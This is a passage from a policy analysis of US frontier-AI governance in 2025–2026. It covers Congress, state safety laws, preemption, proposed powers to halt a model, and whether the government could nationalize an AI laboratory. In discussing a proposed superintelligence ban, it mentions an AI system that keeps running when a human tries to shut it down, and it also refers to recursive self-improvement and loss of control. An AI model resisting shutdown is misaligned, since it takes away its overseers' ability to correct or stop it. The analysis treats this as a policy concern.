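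The NSA probably has better evidence than CAISI about what Mythos can do, because it has used the model against real networks. But the agency has its own reasons to want the model, and it keeps most of what it learns secret.

The government can also have the necessary knowledge and fail to use it. The Pentagon's own technicians could have corrected Michael's mistaken warning about live interference with Claude, and Lutnick cited nothing from CAISI when he restricted Fable. Aghion and Tirole treat the superior as one person, but in Washington the officials who make decisions often work in different offices from those with the relevant knowledge. Hiring more experts will therefore help only if the decision-makers have to consult them.

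The administration has asked these testers to do more. In August, it told executives that the government would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems and the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempts open models, whose code users can customise. Many of these come from China. An executive at one company complained that open models could be just as dangerous. The government could not withdraw an open model, but by testing one it would at least learn what to defend against.

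### Do civil servants restrain leaders or obstruct them?

Career officials usually stay when presidents change, which on one view makes them a restraint on political leaders. They know the law and the technology, can tell a cabinet secretary that an order is unlawful or unwise, and are harder to replace than political appointees. McBride adds that governments need competent officials to carry out anything ambitious.

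The opposing view is that voters choose a president partly to change what the government does, so officials who delay his orders substitute their own judgment for the voters'. Trump's supporters have long made this argument against the intelligence agencies. The argument is stronger for AI, because a rule that takes an agency a year to agree on may apply to models that nobody uses any more. Businesses also suffer when two parts of one department give them different instructions.

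Events in 2025 and 2026 support the second view less than they might seem to. Political leaders made most of the abrupt policy changes, including Trump's reversal on Nvidia's chips and Lutnick's brief restrictions on Anthropic. The Air Force's letters are a better example of administrative confusion, though they too followed from Hegseth's attempt to ban a supplier whose products military contractors already used.

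The NSA is the best example of officials restraining a leader, but those officials preserved their own use of a powerful hacking tool. Specialists tend to protect their agency's mission, which meant arguing for access at the NSA but might mean arguing for caution at CAISI. Officials also slowed Hegseth's ban more than they stopped it, since most of the department had removed Claude by the autumn. An agency with less valuable expertise than the NSA would probably have had to comply sooner.

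## What can Congress and the US states control?

Congress has the legal power to regulate frontier AI at every stage, from the supply of chips to the use of a finished model. By early December 2026, it had passed no general law on how companies build or release their models. California and New York had acted first, mainly by requiring developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

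### The tools Congress has

Congress can pass statutes, control spending and investigate, and the Senate confirms senior officials. Statutes are the most powerful of these tools because they can bind private companies and stay in force when the president changes. On 3 December 2026, Trump signed a bipartisan law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that new data centres must now plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or build their own power supply. The law also shortens the time for environmental challenges and limits who can bring them, so it will probably help AI companies more than it restrains them.

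Congress's power over spending matters most when a president wants something new and expensive. For 2027, the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes resistance in both chambers to funding so much of the defence budget this way, which House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated". Annual spending bills give Congress more control, because it can add conditions or change its mind every year.

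Committees can compel testimony and documents with subpoenas. They cannot order a company to change anything, but the prospect of a hearing sometimes prompts it to change. In November, Nvidia's Jensen Huang admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. US intelligence officials had concluded that she was a Chinese asset, though Huang says he never believed she was a spy. On 1 December, he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had obeyed the law, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Before he testified, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

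Congress can also publish information that an agency would prefer not to disclose. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that revealed the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. According to Lau and colleagues, the department had cleared 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies.

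The power to confirm officials has given the Senate less influence over AI. Senators vote on the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but not on White House advisers or the leaders of a presidential task force. A president can also appoint an acting official, as Trump did with Bill Pulte before Jay Clayton took over as intelligence director.

### Why no general law passed

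Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. Several would put different departments in charge. The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the Commerce Department the main role. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models, while Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let Homeland Security order shutdowns.

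Different committees oversee those departments, and a committee gains influence if its department gets the job. A single AI committee could reduce this rivalry. But Semafor reported in November that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee, but Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over him on 1 December.

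A bill that gets through committee usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to prolong debate indefinitely. In the Congress that begins in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. If they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber if every member votes, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

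In 2026, though, the main AI safety bills did not get far enough to face a filibuster or veto. Republican leaders controlled what reached the floor, and many were unconvinced that Congress should act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying in September that companies could "self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would gain support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch law.

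The veto may still have mattered, because leaders have little reason to spend floor time on a bill the president will reject. Trump had called concern about AI a "hoax". Stanton (2026) says in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans took their cue from him.

### Should federal law override state law?

Under a doctrine called preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use this power by including a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in Trump's tax bill. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general objected. Dario Amodei warned that the ban would leave states unable to act, with no national policy to replace their rules, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

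Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order. On 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and California's frontier AI law took effect three weeks later.

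On 20 March 2026, the White House went back to Congress with four pages of recommendations. It asked Congress to put the administration's AI policy into law, including limits on state regulation, though states could still enforce general child-protection laws against AI-generated abuse material. *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II* (treeofwoe, 2026) points out that Trump needed legislation for the policy to outlast his presidency.

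The FRONTIER Act followed in June. It would impose federal safety duties on large developers and override state laws on AI development for three years. The override made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. After the November elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill so it would override only weaker state laws. Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

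Supporters of a single national rule argue that frontier developers sell the same model everywhere, so one state's demands can affect customers and companies in all the others. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that conflicting local rules are costly and confusing, and wants federal law to preempt at least state rules on AI development. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal by former White House adviser Dean Ball, would bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years and, in return, require large developers to disclose how they assess risks and how they intend their models to behave. People harmed by AI could still sue under ordinary common law.

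The case against preemption depends partly on what Congress would replace the state laws with. Cantwell opposes overriding them with a weak federal standard. Even a strong standard could become outdated, leaving states unable to fill the gap while Congress argued over a new one. That risk is serious because Congress has taken this long to pass anything. Trahan's revision would avoid this risk, but companies would lose most of the uniformity they want from preemption.

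### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; report on models and incidents |
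| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Neither law requires a developer to get permission to train or release a model. They mostly give officials and the public information that companies might otherwise withhold. Under SB 53, California can also fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the company writes the framework, and a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. In Aghion and Tirole's model, better-informed officials gain little if they cannot overrule the company. Publicity,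 or a lawsuit that uses the disclosures, might put more pressure on a developer than the fine would.

Under the 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. That could influence which models companies release, but much would depend on the certifiers' competence. Illinois also has a measure on frontier developers, SB 315, which was not yet in force in November 2026.

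States and local governments have more direct control over inputs, because data centres need land and power. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But a company can often build elsewhere, and the new permitting law may leave some communities with fewer ways to stop a project.

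### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. They won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which may affect enforcement even where the legislature stays Republican.

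The quickest change in Washington will probably be in investigations, since these need no presidential signature. When four members of Congress wrote to Howard Lutnick about the Fable suspension in June, he could ignore them. A committee chair with a majority can issue a subpoena. Lau and colleagues report plans to examine:

- the administration's chip export decisions and its role in Huang's reinstatement;
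- whether AI companies disclose safety incidents;
- federal agencies' use of AI surveillance.

House Democrats have begun asking whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The administration can fight subpoenas in court for months, but companies have weaker grounds to refuse them, so Congress may learn about officials' dealings with AI developers mainly from the developers.

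### Chips in the defence bill

Some lawmakers did not want to wait until January. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act almost every year, and members often attach measures that might fail alone. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the 2027 bill by 15 October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In early December, negotiators were still considering several additions on chips:

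- The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them, and let Congress block export licences.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking equipment.

The ban would limit the president much more than the power to block licences would. The Business Times compares that power to the one Congress has over arms sales. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, because the president can veto the resolution. Under a statutory ban, a president who wanted to sell the chips would need a new law.

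Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump would have to sign a defence bill containing such measures because he wants its military funding. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65 per cent. West may be too confident about the signature, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, although Congress overrode him. The measures could also be removed before the bill passes. A measure to give American buyers priority for chips was dropped from the final text of the 2025 bill after Huang met Trump.

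Huang's main argument against tighter controls is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips. Policymakers have to weigh this real drawback against the computing power that Chinese AI developers would gain from Nvidia in the meantime.

The chip measures mostly concern inputs and would not restrict how the American military uses AI. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called in October for the defence bill to limit military use as well. Such limits would settle in law some of the questions that Anthropic tried to settle by contract.

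### Amodei's five rules

On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would go much further than the state laws, because it would reach training and the use of models inside a company. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and the Greek outlet Infocom set out his five rules:

1. Developers would assess risks before training a powerful model or using it internally, as well as before release.
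2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.
5. Officials could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

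The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Developers would remain liable for harm under ordinary law even if they followed the new rules.

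Amodei and Trump both worry about China catching up. Trump uses the danger to argue for lighter rules, while Amodei wants Congress to pass the three chip bills so that American companies keep enough of a lead to develop their models more carefully. His plan depends on export controls working, and Huang's admission that chips had reached China suggests they have worked imperfectly.

Others think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence. Their bill defines it partly by an AI system's ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. They would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Amodei replies that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

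### Who should be able to stop a model?

Several of these proposals include a power to halt a model, but they differ a lot in who would hold it. Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared with members of Congress before the five rules appeared, has the narrowest power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Commerce could suspend a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and that no other agency could suspend one.

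| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Training, release, internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | The system causes certain catastrophic incidents | Use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Release, use |
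| Amodei's five rules | The government | Failed safety tests, or capabilities past a threshold without matching safeguards | Training, release, internal use |

Supporters of new powers argue that a dangerous model could do harm faster than Congress can legislate. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to a tree that takes a day to say hello. The government already intervenes without a clear statute, as it did with Fable. Hawley approves of the administration's informal testing but wants more "process around it" so that the testing continues.

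The Cato Institute warns that a president with the power to shut down dangerous models could use it against companies he dislikes, or to censor models whose answers offend him. It cites the administration's treatment of Anthropic as evidence that officials use broad discretion unfairly. Cato would accept a narrow power if it had a clear numerical threshold, belonged to one named agency, and could be used only after the government had proved its case to a judge. Judges could hear urgent cases quickly, as they do with other emergency requests.

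The FRONTIER Act's emergency order is the sort of power Cato fears, because the Commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will, would make the finding. Under Anthropic's draft, Lutnick would have needed a judge's approval to suspend Fable, rather than just a letter. He would have had to show that the jailbreak created a near-term risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which would have been difficult if less capable models could do the same thing. But a ban on suspensions by other agencies might not stop the Pentagon from refusing to buy from a company and labelling it a security risk. Requiring a judge's approval also doesn't guarantee close scrutiny, given how far the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon on national security.

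Cato's burden of proof would also be hard to meet because the company usually holds the evidence. An agency that had to prove a model dangerous using only what the developer chose to disclose would rarely succeed, even when the danger was real. Anthropic's draft would partly address this by requiring registered outside evaluators to report imminent risks to Commerce within 72 hours. Amodei's embedded evaluators could see more, including warnings that a company had ignored during training.

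## Could a government take over an AI laboratory?

The US government could take over an AI laboratory if Congress authorized it and the government compensated the owners. A president who tried it without Congress would probably lose in court, though officials might copy the models first. A president can more easily have the government buy shares in a company, require the company to fill government orders before other customers' orders, or make it so dependent on the government's goodwill that it does what officials ask.

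People use "nationalization" for four arrangements that give a government different powers. Ownership means holding shares, but a government could own a tenth of a laboratory and have no influence on its next model. Seizure means taking a company's property and running it against the owners' wishes. Under compelled production, the company stays private but must accept orders it would otherwise refuse. Soft nationalization is growing government control through contracts, rules and pressure, without taking ownership. A government could decide who may use a laboratory's next model without owning any of the laboratory.

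### A state-run project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a takeover. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he forecasts that the US government will have some form of national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI would match people at most intellectual work, and he expects superintelligence soon afterwards. He thinks literal nationalization is possible but unnecessary. The laboratories would "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

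He argues that if superintelligence makes existing arsenals obsolete, whoever commands it has something like a nuclear force, which it would be absurd to leave to a chief executive or a nonprofit board. He trusts courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders more than a start-up's internal rules. He also thinks a private company cannot keep out Chinese spies without the state's help in vetting researchers and guarding data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. It also cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

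A merged project could also be more careful. Competing companies risk losing customers if they pause, but a single project well ahead of China could delay a training run by three months if its safety test results were ambiguous. Dario Amodei has asked for a law to pace the whole industry because of a similar worry about competition.

The weak point of a state AI project is the government's competence, and Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident of it. After Einstein warned Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for his research, and in 1941 an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. A state project would also remove a check on the government. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company, but a researcher inside the project could only object or resign. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate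 confirm the project's key officials, but they might still answer to a president who could dismiss them.

By December 2026, part of his forecast had come true. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, and the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back a model. But the laboratories were still competing, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public.

### Gradual control, or none

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who study AI governance, think a single national project is unlikely. They expect the US government to add controls gradually as its security concerns grow. It might begin by requiring reports on large training runs, then station permanent staff inside laboratories, as the nuclear regulator does at power plants, and eventually require its approval for training runs, customers or executives. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have built frontier AI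 into the rest of their businesses, so a takeover would be very hard. Many officials also credit private competition for America's lead, and they can probably get most of what they want with less drastic measures.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides this process into stages. The government first gains visibility, through testing and incident reports. It then gets a say over risky releases, and later brings laboratories into classified work and directs some of their capacity. A takeover becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis strikes. The article lists four possible triggers:

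- a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold;
- a major advance that regulators discover too late;
- a military that has come to depend on the models;
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

One paper concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway". Much of what happened in 2026 fits this view, and the NSA's reluctance to give up Mythos looks like an early case of military dependence. But government control has not grown steadily. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models within weeks, and a judge blocked most of the government-wide ban on Claude. The term is also too broad if it includes any duty to report, since airlines and drug companies have long had such duties. It is more useful for cases where the government takes away a decision the company would otherwise make, as when the White House stopped Anthropic from admitting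 more partners to Project Glasswing.

Some critics reject the idea of a state project altogether. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI to electricity. Every tank factory needs electricity, but private inventors developed it, private companies still supply most of it, and governments stayed militarily strong as customers. The comparison works well for AI that helps an office or a factory, but less well for a model that can itself break into foreign networks.

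*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner's forecast makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to eliminate earlier existential threats because they treated them as threats to national security rather than to humanity's survival. An openly declared American project would give Beijing a reason to start its own. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that each major technological revolution prompts calls for central management or public ownership.

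### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, gives presidents broad powers over private industry. President Biden used its information-gathering section, Title VII, in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The Commerce Department proposed rules for regular reporting, but President Trump revoked Biden's order before the rules took effect.

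Title I of the Defense Production Act is most often used to put government orders first. If a cloud company has no spare computing power, a priority order can make it serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers. Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" and require companies to accept contracts. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War. It has rarely used that power since, although Trump and Biden both redirected medical supplies under the act during the pandemic. The power's limits therefore remain largely untested.

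In February 2026, Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separately considers two demands he could have meant. The first was for the existing Claude model under a contract without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons. The Pentagon could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it was a new product, because it did not sell Claude without those limits to anyone, and the regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the act's sweeping language on allocation arguably favours the government.

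The other possible demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the model's own refusals, which looks much more like ordering a new product. In a similar dispute, a judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, saying Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on a weaker law than the Defense Production Act, but Anthropic could also have argued that its training choices are expression and that forced retraining would therefore violate the First Amendment.

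No court had to decide the question, because the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the Friday of Hegseth's deadline, according to Lawfare, and turned to the supply chain designation instead. The two measures are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is too risky to buy, while the earlier threat implied that the government needed it.

Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, argues that the Defense Production Act exists to mobilise industry in emergencies, not to impose contract terms a company has rejected. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that using the act to impose such terms would shatter bipartisan support for it, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The act needs that support because it expires unless Congress renews it. Presidents usually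 benefit when Congress does nothing, but in this case they would lose their power under the act. The extension in force during the dispute ran only until September 2026, so any later order would depend on a renewal.

The allocation power might also let a government take over frontier development without seizing any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president could direct scarce computing power to a state project and leave too little for anyone else to train a frontier model. Companies would keep their offices, shares and existing models, but only the government could build the next generation. Such a use of the power would be far more ambitious than rationing copper, and courts have recently been sceptical of claims to vast powers under ambiguous laws. The Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that reasoning.

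### The steel seizure

The leading case on seizure also comes from the Korean War. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills so that arms production would continue. The owners sued. In June, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to do this, and he returned the mills.

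Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. He put presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the action. The president's power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. President and Congress may share power in this "zone of twilight", and the result depends heavily on events.
3. The action goes against the will of Congress. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and the action survives only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot limit.

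Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had already laid down other ways to deal with such disputes.

An ordinary priority order to an AI laboratory under the Defense Production Act would fall in the first category. If a president seized a laboratory to stop a dangerous model, government lawyers would probably argue that the seizure belonged in the second, since Congress has never legislated on such an emergency. The company could answer that the 1950 act originally let presidents requisition property and that Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The president can still take over a plant under the Selective Service Act of 1948 if its owner refuses a compulsory military order, but that law covers "articles or materials", a phrase that fits a hosted AI model poorly. In most circumstances the company would have the better argument.

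Winning in court might not help the company much, though. The Supreme Court settled the steel case quickly, within two months, and the owners got back the same mills they had lost. Officials who held a laboratory for two months could copy its model weights and learn its methods, and no judge could fully reverse that. A laboratory would need a court order within hours to prevent this, but Anthropic waited more than two weeks for its first injunction against the Pentagon.

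Truman's compliance is also weaker evidence of the courts' power than it first appears, because he was very unpopular in 1952. Posner and Vermeule could argue that politics restrained him as much as law did.

### What a takeover would cost

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation, normally the market price, when it takes private property for public use. This requirement doesn't prevent a lawful seizure, and the government can often take the property first and pay later. But a leading laboratory would be extremely expensive. OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The two sides would probably also argue for years about what the company was worth before anyone expected a takeover.

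A government usually owes a company no compensation when its rules reduce the company's profits. Courts consider how much value the owner has lost and what the owner could reasonably have expected, and they seldom find that ordinary regulation amounts to a taking. A government may therefore get much of what it wants without compensating the owner, by deciding when a laboratory may release a model and to whom. This is a strong reason to expect gradual control rather than a purchase or seizure.

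### Shares without control

The American government has recently bought stakes in companies without seizing them. In August 2025, Trump called on Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign over past ties to China. Days later, Trump announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* puts the government's payment at up to $8.9 billion, while Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, gives $11.1 billion, which includes grants Intel had already received. The money came from existing programmes, so Trump did not need a new law. The government got no seat on Intel's board.

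In 2025, the U.S. government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions, without making a large investment. A golden share in an AI laboratory could matter much more for directing frontier AI than a tenth of the laboratory's stock. China's government also holds small stakes in technology companies, and Gulf rulers own some AI companies outright.

By late 2026, the Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies, according to the Cato Institute. Trump also considered taking a stake in Nvidia, but said he was worried about legal issues such as insider trading. Tad DeHaven of Cato compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. A stake in Nvidia would give officials a financial reason to approve its export licences.

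### Proposals for public ownership in 2026

In June 2026, Trump said AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the American public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly first raised the idea with him in 2025. In July, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a more specific version. *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) found no sign that Anthropic had made a similar offer. When TIME later asked Trump about taking stakes in both companies, he said "I might."

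A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $70 billion at the valuation the company was seeking, but it would not by itself let the government choose what OpenAI trains. CNA's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for much more control, under which large AI companies would give the government half their shares and board representation so that the public could "stop what's bad" as well as share the profits. Two law professors have proposed a milder tax that companies would pay in stock, without giving the government a controlling stake. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Anthropic is exploring payments to Americans from taxes on the AI sector. Both would distribute money but leave decisions with the companies.

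Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, warns that a government with shares in an AI laboratory would care more about its returns than about the public interest. This could be a serious problem if the government held half the shares. Officials would have to decide whether to delay a model whose launch would raise the value of the government's investment, and they might be tempted to treat a competitor's model more harshly.

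Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, suggests in NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* that talk of nationalization may arise because AI companies facing unlimited liability want the state to rescue them. However, Karp runs a competing kind of software business, and Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) points out that neither Amodei nor Altman has called for nationalization. Journalist Spencer Ackerman does call for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs.

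Congress has only considered studying a takeover. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to hand over model weights for government testing on request or face fines of at least $1 million a day. If superintelligence seemed likely, the Energy Department would draw up options for Congress, "including potential nationalization", but the bill would not authorise a takeover.

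### Nuclear energy and encryption

The United States has tried to control powerful technologies before, with very different results. In 1946, the Atomic Energy Act created a state monopoly over nuclear energy. It gave the government ownership of fissionable material and almost all the plants that produced it, and made a wide range of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone created it. The Act also moved control from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members needed Senate confirmation.

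Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and nuclear bills went through it. The committee therefore had both secret information and legislative power, unlike the many committees that compete over AI today. Private contractors still ran much of the nuclear complex, and from 1954 companies could own reactors under licence. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, a conflict of interest that Congress ended only in 1974 by splitting the commission up.

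Attempts to control encryption mostly failed. In 1993, the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, a device designed by the NSA to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Few people wanted a phone whose calls the government could decrypt. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass police access while keeping the encryption. The government gave up on Clipper within a few years.

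Export limits on encryption lasted longer. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, who could sell stronger products. Daniel Bernstein, who as a graduate student had wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protected his source code. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court reached a decision.

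| | Nuclear energy, 1946 | Encryption, 1990s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who developed it | Government, with contractors and universities | Government, academics and companies | Mostly private companies |
| Scarce inputs | Uranium and enrichment plants | Almost none | Advanced chips, electricity and capital |
| Ease of copying | Material impossible to copy | Very easy | Easy once someone has the weights |
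| Main customers | The state | Businesses and individuals | Businesses, individuals and the state |
| Foreign alternatives | None yet | Widely available | Chinese models, many of them open |

Training a frontier model resembles producing nuclear energy in that both depend on large, visible facilities and a few suppliers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) finds that AI's supply chain is even more concentrated. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each type of controlled nuclear good he considered, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. He proposes that the United States and its allies run frontier training through a public-private partnership, starting with a pilot project. He thinks this would be more legitimate than leaving it to Big Tech or one state. Access to advanced chips would be an incentive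 to join.

Once developers publish a model's weights, controlling it looks much more like controlling encryption software, because an American takeover would not remove the copies on foreign servers. A state monopoly could therefore cover only abilities that no open model had matched. A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to control than encryption software was, as the Fable shutdown showed.

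Frontier AI also differs from both precedents. In 1946, the government already owned most of what it monopolised, and no single company held the secret of encryption. Taking over an AI laboratory would mean taking a business from its investors while millions of people were using its product. Officials also knew what enriched uranium and a cipher could do, but a laboratory may not know what its model can do until after training it. A stockpile of uranium lasts for centuries, but a seized model could be outdated within months, and the government would need the laboratory's researchers to stay and build the next one.

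## How much power stays with the companies?

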